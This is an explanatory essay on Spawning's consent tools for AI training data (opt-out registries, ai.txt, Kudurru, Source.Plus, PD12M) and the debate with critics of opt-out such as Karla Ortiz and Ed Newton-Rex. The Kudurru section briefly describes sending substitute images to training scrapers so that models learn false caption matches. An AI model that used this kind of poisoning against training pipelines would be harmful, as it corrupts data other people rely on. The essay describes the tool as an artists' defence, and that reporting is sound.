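# Jordan Meyer's case for consent signals in AI training data, and the critics of opt-out

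## The Stable Diffusion opt-out and the artists who rejected it, 2022 to 2023

Jordan Meyer is the co-founder and chief executive of Spawning, a company that builds tools for artists to tell AI developers whether they may train on their work. Spawning launched in September 2022, weeks after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run. Illustrators were learning that these programs could imitate their work when prompted with their names, and that developers had used their pictures without asking. Spawning let artists search the training data and opt out. By December, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had agreed to honor the opt-outs in its next model, and by March 2023 Spawning had counted about 80 million. Some artists still rejected the scheme because they believed nobody should have to opt out. The concept artist Karla Ortiz made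 this argument most forcefully.

Accounts of who founded Spawning differ. VentureBeat and other outlets credited Mat Dryhurst, an artist and academic in Berlin, and his wife Holly Herndon, a musician. Input's *This couple is launching an organization to protect artists*, published on launch day, says Spawning began as a partnership of four people: the couple, and Meyer and Patrick Hoepner, the two founders of the software studio WolfBear. The shorter list probably stuck because Dryhurst and Herndon were already known for their work with AI (in 2021 they had released a synthetic version of Herndon's voice for others to use) and because Dryhurst did most of the talking to reporters. The early defence of the scheme is therefore mostly in Dryhurst's words, not Meyer's.

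The dispute is over whether developers may train on a work when its owner has said nothing. An opt-out rule allows training unless the owner objects, while an opt-in rule requires the owner's agreement first. Owners who state a preference get the same result under either rule, but nearly all the owners of several billion pictures say nothing. Spawning intended to record both objections and agreements. At the launch, Dryhurst predicted that more artists would eventually opt in than out, once developers had shown them some respect.

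### How a list of links becomes an image model

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Stable Diffusion's pairs came from LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion captioned image links compiled by the European non-profit LAION. Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, told a US Senate subcommittee that the model was trained on a filtered subset of two billion pairs (*Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, 2023). The figure in other accounts is 2.3 billion.

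LAION-5B is in effect an enormous table that links to pictures but does not contain them. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organisation downloaded the pictures, computed numerical summaries of them, used these to score how well each picture matched its text, and then discarded the pictures. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, an unsigned company post, describes each row as containing a link, a caption, the matching score, and estimates of whether the image carries a watermark or is "unsafe". No column records the web page where the link came from, so information about ownership and licensing is lost at this stage.

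To use the table, a developer first selects rows, for instance by leaving out the unsafe images. A program then follows the remaining links and downloads each picture directly from the server that holds it. Training starts after the download. The model processes the pictures together with their captions and adjusts its internal settings until it connects "dog" with the look of fur, or "bleak" with a certain kind of scene. The finished model runs without the table or the pictures.

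This order of events limits what an opt-out can do. A developer can honour an objection by skipping the link when downloading the images, but once a model has been trained, removing the link from the table does not change the model. The table lists only links, so each objection must also be tied to a link, and a painting posted at six addresses needs six objections.

Have I Been Trained, Spawning's website for searching the datasets and opting works out, was built around those links. The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* describes searching by keyword, such as an artist's name, or by uploading a picture to find similar ones. For PetaPixel's *You Can Now Check if Your Photos Were Used to Train AI* (2022), the writer uploaded a published photograph, got a match of "97% similarity", and then found other frames from the same shoot. The writer took this as confirmation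 that AI image generators had used the photographs, but a match showed only that the link was in LAION-5B. Stable Diffusion's developers had filtered out more than half of that list before training, so a matched picture may not have been used to train the model.

### Stability AI's promise

An opt-out request has no effect unless a developer agrees to honor it. Dryhurst told VentureBeat that Spawning had been talking to Stability AI and LAION for months, and in December 2022 Spawning announced that Stability AI would exclude opted-out works from the training of Stable Diffusion 3. In MIT Technology Review's *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion* (2022), Dryhurst gave artists "around a couple of weeks" to respond. The deadline was eventually extended to March 3, 2023.

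Stability AI did not think it was obliged to offer the opt-out. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, wrote on Twitter that the company saw "no legal reason" for it and was curious how a model trained on different data would behave. Stability AI (2023) told the House of Representatives in May that training was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. In the same passage, it said it would honour opt-outs in upcoming releases because creators felt strongly about the issue. In the US, the opt-out was therefore voluntary, and artists had no contract or statute to rely on if Stability AI changed its mind.

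Opt-outs had a firmer legal basis in Europe, where the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows commercial mining of works unless the owner has reserved the rights. The think tank Open Future regarded Spawning as the first large-scale attempt to use that clause, and Spawning's founders cited it when critics said that no law required developers to honor opt-outs.

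### Where the 80 million came from

Spawning published its count of opt-outs soon after the deadline. HOLO's *78 Million Artworks Removed from AI Training, Artist-Activist Group Says* quotes one version of the announcement, and most reports rounded the figure to 80 million. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that a little over 40,000 came through Have I Been Trained. The other 79 million or more came through platforms such as ArtStation, where artists post portfolios, and large rights holders such as the stock-image company Shutterstock.

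The 40,000 figure counts works, though some coverage reported it as a number of artists. Open Future's summary of the announcement refers to "individual artworks", and the two figures can only be parts of one total if they count the same thing. The number of people behind those works is unknown, but it is presumably lower than 40,000, since one artist could opt out many pictures.

The 80 million opt-outs represent at most about 3.5% of the 2.3 billion training images. The share would be lower if counted exactly, because the opt-outs covered links anywhere in LAION-5B, and some of those would already have been filtered out by Stable Diffusion's developers. The opt-outs are about 1.4% of the full list of 5.8 billion. The works that came in through the website amount to roughly one training image in 57,000.

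It is hard to tell from the bulk figure what artists wanted. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* reports that the partner platforms either let artists opt out or excluded their images by default. Default exclusion is close to an opt-in rule because it treats an artist's silence as refusal, yet it contributed to the opt-out campaign's headline total. In July 2023 Brooks told the Senate that Stability AI would honour over 160 million requests, twice the March total, or at most 7% of the training images.

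### Ortiz's objection

Karla Ortiz, who has designed characters and scenes for Marvel films including *Doctor Strange* and *Black Panther*, immediately rejected the Stability AI agreement. She told MIT Technology Review that having to opt out means "every single artist in the world is automatically opted in". The only remedy she would accept was algorithmic disgorgement, which would require Stability AI to destroy its database and every model trained on artists' work. In December 2022 she was on the board of the Concept Art Association, which was raising $270,000 to put a full-time lobbyist in Washington. She later sued Stability AI, the image-generator company Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt over the use of her work.

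In *AI and Copyright*, her written testimony to the Senate in July 2023, Ortiz (2023) said that artists had never had the chance to truly opt out. She wrote that methods for making a model "unlearn" particular examples were very costly even for small models and unworkable for the largest. A model trained on a painting therefore keeps what it learned from it, and a later opt-out protects the painting only from future models. At the same hearing, Brooks cited 160 million opt-out requests. Both could be right, because Brooks was speaking about future models and Ortiz about those already in use.

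Ortiz cited the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, as precedent for destroying models. It had imposed that remedy on the photo-app company Everalbum and in children's privacy cases. The parallel is imperfect because those cases rested on deception or a breach of privacy law, whereas Ortiz and Stability AI were disputing in court whether training on copyrighted pictures from the open web was legal. The remedy also had a practical limit, because Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion for anyone to copy, and deleting the company's own files would not have recalled the copies.

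The rest of Ortiz's argument is stronger and does not depend on disgorgement. She held that even opt-outs that worked perfectly would wrongly put the work on people who may not read the language of the form, who have a disability or no spare time, or who are not online and do not know that a company holds their data. She asked what happens when a model is updated, when a stranger uploads an artist's picture, or when somebody misses the deadline. She argued that the companies should ask for permission, since they had the money and made the profit, and she called explicit opt-in "the only way forward".

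She asked Congress to:

- reaffirm that copyright requires a human author;
- empower existing agencies to regulate training data, with disclosure of what developers use, limits on the kinds of data they may use, and an end to the practice of gathering data as research and then using it commercially;
- give people whose data developers had used without consent a right to sue in federal court for statutory damages.

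Ortiz's numbered requests do not include the destruction of existing models. In written replies to Senator Tillis that August, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz*, Ortiz (2023) also proposed a tax on companies that replace jobs with generative AI and advised against copying the EU's text and data mining exception. Tillis had asked what creators could do to make their work easier to attribute, such as adding metadata. Ortiz replied that the US had spent decades removing the formalities authors once had to complete for copyright protection, and that anyone who wants to use a work is already responsible for finding the author and asking. On this view, an opt-out list brings back a formality. She also said she would prefer her work never to be used for training, so a better-designed opt-out form would not have satisfied her.

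In the same MIT Technology Review article, Dryhurst replied that he hoped the service would add to legislation or make up for its absence until there were clear industry standards or regulation. He was addressing what artists could do that winter, with a new model about to be trained and no statute imminent, rather than disputing Ortiz's principle. No direct reply from Meyer to Ortiz has surfaced, though he may have made one.

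### What else the critics said

Early criticism from outside the art world came from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*, they estimated the cost of the burden that Ortiz described. If artists wanted to withdraw 100 million images, and each took a minute to upload, check against the search results and mark, the work would cost $25 million at $15 an hour. That was about a quarter of all the money Stability AI had raised.

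This does not hold up well as a forecast, because almost nobody opted out that way. At the same rate, the 40,000 works that came through the website cost artists about $10,000. But the gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's underlying point. Fewer than one in 2,000 opt-outs came from individuals, and the pair concluded that even the opt-outs' small effect depended on organisations acting for artists. An illustrator with no ArtStation account and no stock agency had to opt out by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor blamed developers for leaving such work to others, and not Spawning, whose tool they saw as an attempt by artists to help other artists. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who became the best-known campaigner against opt-outs, later made the same complaint about the burden in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*.

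Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that many artists did not know that developers were training on their pictures. Spawning's deals with platforms partly addressed this problem, since a platform can exclude the work of a member who has never heard of LAION, but the deals did not help other artists. DeviantArt had already faced a similar objection. According to *Creatives Fight Back*, when the site launched its own image generator, it offered tags marking work as off limits for training, but only to members who asked for them, and members objected to having to ask.

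Copies were a further problem, because art from ArtStation or DeviantArt turns up on other sites without the artist's knowledge. The law student Barbara Rasin (2025) later wrote that a location-based opt-out, which is attached to a web address or site, does very little about copies in places the owner does not control. A unit-based opt-out, which is attached to the work's own file, generally relies on metadata, which Rasin calls inherently unreliable. Spawning's *ai.txt*, a 2023 post proposing a permissions file for websites, acknowledges that such a file cannot reach copies elsewhere. It directs artists to Have I Been Trained, where they could search for copies hosted anywhere on the web and opt those out too, though this works only for copies the artist finds in the datasets the site covers.

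Others doubted that a very small company should oversee opt-outs, which requires checking that the person withdrawing a picture owns it. Spawning said it had reviewed each claim by hand, which is feasible for 40,000 pictures but hardly for 80 million. Tools for withdrawing an artist's whole output at once were not ready in time for Stable Diffusion 3. Spawning also could not force anyone to honour the opt-outs. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Midjourney offered artists no opt-out in March 2023. Dryhurst had admitted to VentureBeat that complete enforcement was impossible, because anyone can scrape the web. He was betting that most people would use a few models from large organisations, which would have little reason to ignore a ready-made list. Artists could register their wishes once instead of chasing each company. Spawning later built that idea into its Do Not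 Train Registry, a database of opted-out links.

Others argued that training did not require artists' consent. Brooks told the Senate that a model learns ideas, facts and structures, none of which copyright protects, much as a student does in a gallery. He said training data "is not stored in the model" and doubted that the technology would exist without this "free learning". Ortiz rejected the comparison with a student and cited a study by researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University, who had found close reproductions of training images in an estimated 1.88% of the outputs they examined. That finding casts doubt on Brooks's claim about storage, but it does not settle whether training is fair use, since a court could object to the reproductions and still permit the learning. If Brooks was right about the law, developers could decide how far to respect an American artist's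 opt-out.

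## Meyer's argument for one shared consent signal, from 2023

In 2023 several large AI companies set up opt-outs. In August OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot, a crawler that follows links from page to page and collects text for its language models. In September it added a web form for artists who wanted their images left out of training. Google and Meta introduced separate schemes. Spawning had spent a year asking developers to honour opt-outs, but Meyer told WIRED that the spread of separate company schemes was "disappointing". Meyer wanted one signal that every developer would read. Meyer's own remarks are brief, so the detailed reasoning comes from Spawning's unsigned posts.

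Creators cannot keep up with separate schemes. Keller and Warso pointed out in *Defining best practices for opting out of ML training* (2023) that blocking crawlers by name requires a website owner to know about every crawler that collects training data, and to edit the site's files whenever a new one appears. OpenAI's image form required artists to send the company copies of the works they wanted it to ignore. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, called this "ridiculous" in Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping*. OpenAI would not say how many people had completed the process.

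A developer who wants to respect objections has to look for them in several places. DeviantArt put its signal in the technical headers that a server sends with a file. A group led by Adobe had defined a "do not train" entry for a file's metadata, and European publishers had designed a protocol for whole websites. Spawning argued that even well-meaning developers could not support every method. It said the largest would then pick whatever standard suited them and send artists to their own forms, which would not help small organisations and lone researchers work out what they may use.

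Spawning proposed a shared registry where creators would register once and developers would check once. Suppose 10,000 illustrators each want to refuse 20 developers. Separate opt-out schemes would require 200,000 filings, while a shared registry would require 10,000 registrations and 20 developer connections. Adding another developer would require 10,000 more filings under separate schemes, but only one more connection to a shared registry.

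Meyer's argument is sound as far as paperwork is concerned, but it does not address the disagreement with Ortiz. A shared registry could record permissions as easily as refusals, and developers working under an opt-in rule would need such a list to find out who had agreed. With the layer, artists still have to object, but they don't have to repeat the objection to each developer.

### Why robots.txt misses images

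Websites could already use robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated crawlers may visit, and search engines have generally obeyed it since the 1990s. Spawning argues against relying on it for images, first because compiling a list such as LAION-5B is a separate step from downloading the images on it. Crawlers check robots.txt when they read web pages and record the links. The developer's program, which may run months or years later, downloads each image directly and usually doesn't check the file.

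An illustrator who finds her work in LAION-5B and then adds a robots.txt file is therefore too late. The dataset already contains links to her pictures, and anyone who uses it can still fetch the pictures. The file can also be in the wrong place. If a blog embeds a picture from her server, a crawler reading the blog's page finds the link but follows the blog's robots.txt instead of hers.

Spawning proposed ai.txt in May 2023 to fix both faults. A website's owner puts the file at the site's root, as with robots.txt, and uses it to allow or refuse training on the media hosted there. When developers download a picture, they are supposed to check the ai.txt file on the site that hosts it, even if they found the link elsewhere. Spawning said its software would pass these permissions to developers.

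The timing advantage is less fundamental than it sounds. Keller (2024), in *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers*, noted that developers could equally promise to check robots.txt again at the time of training. Spawning accepted that this was possible but said that rechecking the file for each of a billion links would take too much time and computing. This objection is not entirely convincing, because one robots.txt file covers a whole site, so a developer could store the answer, and reading ai.txt involves much the same work. The difference is that Spawning offered to read ai.txt for developers and give them the results in bulk.

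Robots.txt has another weakness that checking it later would not fix. Thomson and Eggert (2024), in *Expressing preferences for data use*, explained that the format identifies crawlers by name and gives site owners no way to specify a purpose. An owner who welcomes search engines but refuses AI training has to guess which crawlers do which, and will always miss new ones. Ai.txt applies only to training, so the owner can refuse training without blocking search engines.

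The case against robots.txt is weaker for text. The words are in the page itself, so crawling alone collects enough to train a language model, and the crawler checks robots.txt when it collects them. Ai.txt also added another signal when Spawning thought there were already too many. According to *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024), neither ai.txt nor any of the similar proposals had been widely adopted. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) still listed ai.txt among several competing protocols.

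### The registry and the software that reads it

Creators can add links to the Do Not Train Registry by searching Have I Been Trained, using a browser extension, or registering a whole domain. Partner platforms can add links in bulk. By September 2023 Spawning claimed more than 1.4 billion opt-outs, up from 80 million in March. Keller and Warso attribute both the March total and the later growth mainly to deals with large platforms and rights holders.

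Developers reach the registry through an API, a connection that lets one program query another. Keller and Warso thought Spawning stood out in 2023 because it offered this API and because the API also gathered opt-outs from other systems. Spawning had partly added the European publishers' protocol in July of that year.

Data Diligence is a software package that adds these checks to a developer's download program. According to its documentation, *datadiligence*, the program sends its list of links to Spawning's API before downloading and gets back only those that nobody has opted out. It then requests the remaining files and checks them for DeviantArt's "no AI" headers and the metadata entry that Adobe's group defined. If it finds either, the developer can drop the file before training. The package can also check files already on a developer's disk.

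The first check uses much less bandwidth than the second, since it removes a link before anyone downloads the picture. The second covers artists who have never heard of Spawning but whose platform or editing software has marked their work. Neither check catches every opt-out. The documentation lists three supported methods (Spawning's API, the headers and the metadata), which do not include robots.txt. *Spawning Data Diligence*, an entry in datalicenses.pages.dev's catalogue of such tools, says that coverage depends on which opt-out methods the package supports, and dates the latest release to October 2024.

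Checking for objections during the download also gives every model a cut-off date. Keller recommended that developers set this date as close as possible to the start of training and publish it with the model. Artists would then at least know whether they had objected in time.

### One drawing in three places

Suppose an illustrator posts a drawing on her own website. A blogger embeds it, so the blog's visitors load it from the illustrator's server. Somebody else saves the drawing and uploads it to a third site. There are now two files, and a crawler can find the link to the original on either the illustrator's site or the blog. The table covers the case where the crawler obeys robots.txt and the developer runs all of Spawning's checks.

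| What the illustrator does | Protects her file if the link came from her site? | Protects her file if the link came from the blog? | Protects the copy on the third site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds robots.txt to her site | Yes, if she added it before the crawl | No | No |
| Adds ai.txt to her site | Yes | Yes | No |
| Registers the link to her file | Yes | Yes | Only if Spawning matches it as an exact duplicate, or she finds and registers it |
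| Adds "do not train" metadata to her file before posting it | Yes, after download | Yes, after download | Only if the metadata survived the copying |

Ai.txt protects her file by either route, as Spawning designed it to, but the copy is harder to protect. Spawning said it automatically opted out exact duplicates and was working on broader detection. A resized or cropped version would presumably escape an exact match, and she would have to find it herself. Metadata can in principle stay with the drawing on any site, but copying often strips it out.

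Spawning acknowledged this, and also that nobody yet had a workable way to opt a work out everywhere at once. Tying each registration to a link causes trouble even on the illustrator's own site. If she reorganises the site, the drawing gets a new address that is not in the registry, although her ai.txt file would still cover it.

A registry could instead recognise the drawing itself. Keller suggested the International Standard Content Code, which software computes from a file's content and which is meant to stay recognisable when an image changes size or brightness. A developer would compute the code for each downloaded picture and look it up. This might catch the third site's copy, but as of 2024 nobody had tested the code on billions of works or used it for opt-outs.

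Thomson and Eggert observed that losing a marking is particularly serious where the law presumes permission, because an unmarked copy then looks free to use. If developers needed a licence first, they would have to leave the unmarked copy alone. Ed Newton-Rex later listed downstream copies as his first objection in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*.

### What obliges a developer to check

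In the European Union, a consent signal can have legal force. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access, and owners cannot refuse. Under Article 4, the text and data mining exception, everyone else must respect an owner's reservation made "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Spawning designed ai.txt to be such a reservation. A commercial developer who ignores a valid reservation loses the exception and needs another legal basis for copying the work.

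The directive does not specify which machine-readable means are sufficient. Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward*, a post from early 2024, claimed that the registry met the requirements of every member state because it combined several methods. That claim was too confident. A few months earlier, Keller and Warso had found no generally recognised standard for a reservation, and Spawning conceded in the same post that the directive was open to judicial interpretation. It was also unclear whether a reservation covers the work itself or only the copy that carries it. If it covers the work, the illustrator may have a legal claim over the copy on the third site, even though none of the tools would have stopped the download.

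The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with rights reservations under Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive. This helps Meyer's argument, because companies that must look for objections have a reason to want them in one place.

Opt-outs had much weaker legal support outside Europe in 2023. Japan had a broad exception that allowed anyone to train on copyrighted work, and the United States had no statute on training. When the US Copyright Office asked for comments that August, the leading AI companies all argued that training was fair use. Keller, writing in Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright*, noted that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Stability AI and Hugging Face still accepted some need to respect opt-outs, at least voluntarily. Google also presented its own scheme, Google-Extended, as compliant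 with Article 4. Keller thought this was almost certainly wrong, because the article lets owners reserve their rights against mining in general, without having to opt out with each company separately. Keller's reading of the law supports Meyer's complaint about separate schemes.

Only two of these companies had committed to Spawning's signals by September 2023, and they promised different things. Stability AI promised to exclude opted-out images from its training data, and Spawning reported in early 2024 that it had done so for Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Cascade. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, agreed to honour opt-outs and to display a Spawning report beside datasets of image links. According to Creative Commons, the organisation behind a widely used family of open licences, the report showed developers which items had been opted out and how to remove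 them. Whoever used the dataset had to decide whether to remove them. OpenAI had agreed only that GPTBot would obey robots.txt.

Meyer hoped that a convenient signal would gain followers before any law required it, much as robots.txt did. But Thomson and Eggert pointed out that robots.txt developed around search, where the site gains visitors and the crawler gains a better index. A developer who skips a picture gets nothing comparable in return. They also recalled GEOPRIV, an earlier project of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. GEOPRIV attached rules for using data to the data itself and failed, possibly because nobody had first established a legal basis for respecting the rules.

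### Kudurru

In October 2023, Spawning launched Kudurru to counter scrapers that ignored every consent signal. The tool watches for the network addresses of machines that are downloading images for training. A participating website can then refuse the request or send back something else. WAMC's *New tools help artists fight AI by directly disrupting the systems* mentions a raised middle finger and a Rick Astley video among the substitutes. Kudurru can do this because LAION-5B holds links to images rather than the images themselves, so each website controls what its links return. A wrong picture can waste the scraper's time and may also teach the model a false match, because the training list still pairs it with the old caption.

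Meyer told the broadcaster that artists should not have to give AI scrapers everything they want to share with their fans. Meyer also admitted there were "unknown attack vectors" and that Spawning would have to adapt if people found ways around Kudurru. Like ai.txt, Kudurru does not protect copies on other people's servers.

Accounts of Kudurru's early success differ. Meyer claimed a two-hour stoppage. In HOLO's *Mat Dryhurst Resurfaces Prescient Data Defence Network* (2025), Dryhurst recalled shutting down "global AI image training for 2 half-hour periods", or one hour in total. The same item shows Kudurru halting img2dataset, a program for downloading large image datasets, in early tests. That fits an interruption to new downloads better than a worldwide halt to training, since developers who already had the images could have kept training.

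The illustrator Molly Crabapple and Neil Turkewitz, a copyright campaigner and former record-industry executive, replied that such tools still burden artists and cannot replace law. Kudurru supports their first point, since artists or their web hosts have to install it and Spawning has to keep it ahead of the scrapers. Meyer could answer the second point as Dryhurst had when discussing the original opt-out, by saying that a tool is available while legislation is pending. But a tool only works until somebody finds a way around it, so it is a poor substitute for a right that artists can enforce in court.

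Some artists wanted both. Kelly McKernan, a painter who was suing Stability AI, welcomed the new disruptive tools, comparing them to protection against a burglar who kept coming back, but did not trust the companies' opt-out programmes. McKernan said that some companies had no such programme and that those with one often made the process difficult.

### Who should run the registry

Open Future, where Keller is director of policy, agreed with Meyer that creators and developers needed common infrastructure but disagreed about who should own it. By 2023 Spawning was a US company with outside investors, and its registry was proprietary. If the registry became the one list everyone consulted, artists and developers would depend on a private firm to maintain it and set its rules.

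Keller and Warso wanted the European Commission to begin with a public list of the free, documented methods owners could use to reserve their rights. Services such as Spawning's could then combine these methods for developers. In the longer run, they argued, a standard independent of any interested party should take over, and both the standard and the systems behind it should be managed as a public good. This partly fit Spawning's plans, since Spawning had said that ai.txt was not meant as a "unilateral standard" and that its software would keep adding other methods.

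By 2024 Keller was arguing for publicly accessible registries over proprietary ones, on the grounds that creators and developers distrusted each other and that any newcomer to AI should be able to use the same list. The Commission could run such a registry, or a non-profit could, with both sides on its board. Alternatively, Spawning and several other operators could run a network of linked registries. Keller expected the network to be the quickest to set up because it needed the least agreement in advance. In the non-profit version, AI developers would have to fund the registry at first, since it would help them meet their duties under the AI Act.

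A publicly owned registry would not make it easier to tell who owns a picture. Spawning said it verified the identity of anyone opting out more than a certain number of works, but Keller and Warso saw nothing in the existing systems designed to stop people from opting out other people's works. Keller thought a new registry would probably have to restrict who could register, and acknowledged that this was hard to reconcile with a directive that lets every rights holder object.

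## Spawning's opt-in platform and Ed Newton-Rex's case against opt-outs, 2024

In May 2024 Spawning launched Source.Plus, a website where developers can search for images and download them in bulk for AI training. Meyer called it a universal "opt-in" platform. Unlike the Do Not Train Registry, which recorded refusals, it was for people willing to supply their work, eventually at a price they chose. That November, Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former Stability AI executive, published ten arguments against opt-outs and concluded that only opt-in was acceptable.

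### Artist-set prices

Spawning started Source.Plus with nearly 40 million images from museums, libraries and similar collections. All were labelled either public domain, meaning copyright no longer applies, or CC0, a notice that the owners have given up their rights. In *Announcing Source.Plus*, the company also promised "premium collections" within months, for which artists would set their own prices and licence terms. Spawning itself charged a flat fee of a tenth of a cent per download.

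If an illustrator offers 2,000 drawings at one cent per download, a developer who takes them all pays $20, and Spawning's fee is $2. The illustrator keeps $18 if the fee comes out of the price, or $20 if Spawning adds it on top. A third-party estimate put Shutterstock's payment for 2,000 images at $15, or three quarters of a cent each, so the illustrator would earn slightly more than that from a single buyer and at least $180 from ten.

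The one-cent price is only an assumption, though, and the illustrator would be competing with 40 million pictures that need no licence. At half a cent per image, one sale could leave the illustrator as little as $8. Developers could also get images more cheaply by scraping them, paying only for computing and bandwidth. Licensing 2.3 billion images, the size of Stable Diffusion's training set, at one cent each would cost $23 million, nearly a quarter of all the money Stability AI had raised by March 2023.

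There is no sign that the paid collections ever opened. A week after the launch, Open Future's *Source.plus* (2024) described them as still planned. In November, Spawning's *It takes a village to raise a dataset* invited users to add their own work to public collections, but only under CC0. Artists who opted in this way had to give up their rights to the work, and Spawning mentioned no payment.

By then Meyer was describing another way to pay artists. Spawning was training an image generator, Public Diffusion, only on public domain and CC0 pictures. Artists would adapt it to their own style and charge subscribers to use the result. In Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, Meyer said artists would get "the bulk of those subscription fees". Spawning hoped to release the model in 2025, but in June 2026 its Hugging Face page listed five datasets and no public models.

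### Public domain images and consent

Spawning did finish a large dataset, PD12M, which contains 12.4 million captioned images for training image generators. Meyer, Padgett and colleagues describe it in *Public Domain 12M* (2024). They collected about 38 million images from museums and libraries, Wikimedia Commons and the wildlife site iNaturalist, keeping only those labelled public domain or CC0. They then removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures, and dropped the half that an automatic model scored as less attractive.

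The team compared the image links with roughly two billion in the Do Not Train Registry and found no matches. Hugging Face had run a similar check on CC3M, an older dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, and found that owners had opted out 25.4% of the links. That figure, which came from a sample according to Spawning's *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance*, suggests that a developer who used CC3M and respected the registry would lose about a quarter of the data.

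The lack of matches for PD12M is weaker evidence than it looks, because the registry lists web addresses. If somebody copied an illustrator's drawing to Wikimedia Commons and wrongly labelled it CC0, the copy's address would not match the original link she had registered.

Weinberg (2024), who believes most AI training is fair use anyway, traced the source of the first photograph he clicked on at Source.Plus. It showed a library reading room and had a CC0 label from Wikimedia Commons. The Wikimedia account that uploaded it seemed to have disappeared. The original was on Pixabay, a free-image site, under a licence more restrictive than CC0. Under Pixabay's terms, however, images uploaded before January 2019 were CC0, and this one dated from 2016, so the label was probably right. Weinberg still wondered whether such labels would be reliable across tens of millions of images.

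Spawning tried to limit these errors. It waited two weeks before downloading newly listed Wikimedia images, which gave Wikimedia's volunteers time to remove mistakes. Users can also flag any picture on Source.Plus, and Spawning hides it while staff review it. But artists whose work is included by mistake still have to find it and object, as they do under an opt-out.

Public domain data mostly avoids the question of consent. Nobody alive can refuse permission for a seventeenth-century engraving, and photographers who chose CC0 years ago may never have considered image generators. A correctly labelled collection still satisfies an opt-in rule, because it uses no work whose owner has kept the right to refuse. But it doesn't help an illustrator who wants to sell a licence, and it leaves gaps in what a model can learn. Meyer said the team had found "something like 10 corgis", too few for Public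 Diffusion to learn the concept. He cited research suggesting that about 600 images could teach a model a new concept. A developer could easily license 600 photographs of corgis, but covering thousands of modern subjects would need the paid market that Source.Plus had only promised.

PD12M also relied indirectly on copyrighted work, because its captions came from Florence-2, a model trained partly on copyrighted material. Spawning used Florence-2 because it knew of no captioning model trained only on the public domain. Spawning also removed the names of artists still living after 1954, so that a model trained on the dataset would not associate a living painter's name with an old picture in a similar style.

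### Newton-Rex and Fairly Trained

Before he became a critic of generative AI, Newton-Rex founded the music company JukeDeck, which TikTok's owner ByteDance bought in 2019, and later led Stability AI's audio team. He resigned in November 2023 because he rejected the company's view that training on copyrighted work was fair use. But his own team's product, Stable Audio, used licensed music and shared revenue with rights holders, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI Audio Team Leader resigns due to disagreement over fair use*.

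In January 2024 Newton-Rex launched Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies generative AI models whose developers had the right to use their training data. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* also accepts training data that is under a suitable open licence or in the public domain worldwide. Developers can therefore earn a certificate without asking any living artist for permission, much as Spawning hoped to do with Public Diffusion. Newton-Rex also organised an open letter against unlicensed training, which more than 50,000 people have signed, according to King's College London's *Ed Newton-Rex*.

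His paper, *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, appeared while the UK government was reportedly considering an opt-out rule. Of its ten arguments, two concern copies that owners cannot control, seven the people who fail to opt out, and one existing models.

### Copies that opt-outs miss

Newton-Rex took from Keller the distinction between location-based opt-outs, which are tied to a web address, and unit-based opt-outs, which are tied to the work's own file. Keller thought location-based opt-outs suited text published on websites, while unit-based ones suited pictures, music and video, which circulate as separate files.

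Newton-Rex argued that neither works for downstream copies, such as a photograph used in an advertisement on another site. Metadata doesn't solve this, since X removes it from uploaded images and plain text cannot carry it.

Spawning largely agreed with him on this point. Keller classified Have I Been Trained as unit-based because artists use it to opt out individual works, but each registration still depends on the file's location.

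Newton-Rex also rejected a more ambitious registry, in which software would compare the contents of a dataset with a central directory of opted-out works. Such software can miss altered pictures, bootleg recordings and screenshots of articles. It may also identify a recording but miss other musicians' performances of the same song. These gaps are serious, especially for songwriters, but software that caught most copies of most pictures would still help illustrators far more than a list of links does.

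An opt-in rule handles unmarked copies better than an opt-out rule, but it can still fail when somebody attaches a false permission to a copy, as Weinberg's search illustrates.

Newton-Rex's other argument about copies concerns smart glasses. A camera worn in a gallery records a painting without visiting a web address or reading a file's metadata, so existing opt-outs cannot apply. He wrote that Meta might train on what its glasses capture, but the TechCrunch report he cited covered only images that wearers ask Meta's AI to analyse. Even so, Spawning had no tool for images captured by smart glasses.

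### Why so few people opt out

In 2024, Newton-Rex cited evidence of a wide gap between what creators say they want and what they do. When AudioSparx, a stock music library, let its artists withdraw from a training deal with Stability AI, 10% did. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, found that 16% of its 100 most visited sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with about 3% of the top million. Yet in a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said AI developers must ask permission before using copyrighted work. Newton-Rex concluded that people did not realise they could opt out.

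That is true of some people. He cites a 404 Media report that many teachers on the online course platform Udemy heard about an opt-out only after the deadline. But the poll and the AudioSparx figure measure different things. People in the poll were asked whether developers should need permission, and some of the 95% might have given it. AudioSparx's artists were responding to a particular licensing deal for a product that shared revenue. According to Stable Audio, all of them could leave. Some who stayed may have missed the message, while others may have wanted the revenue share.

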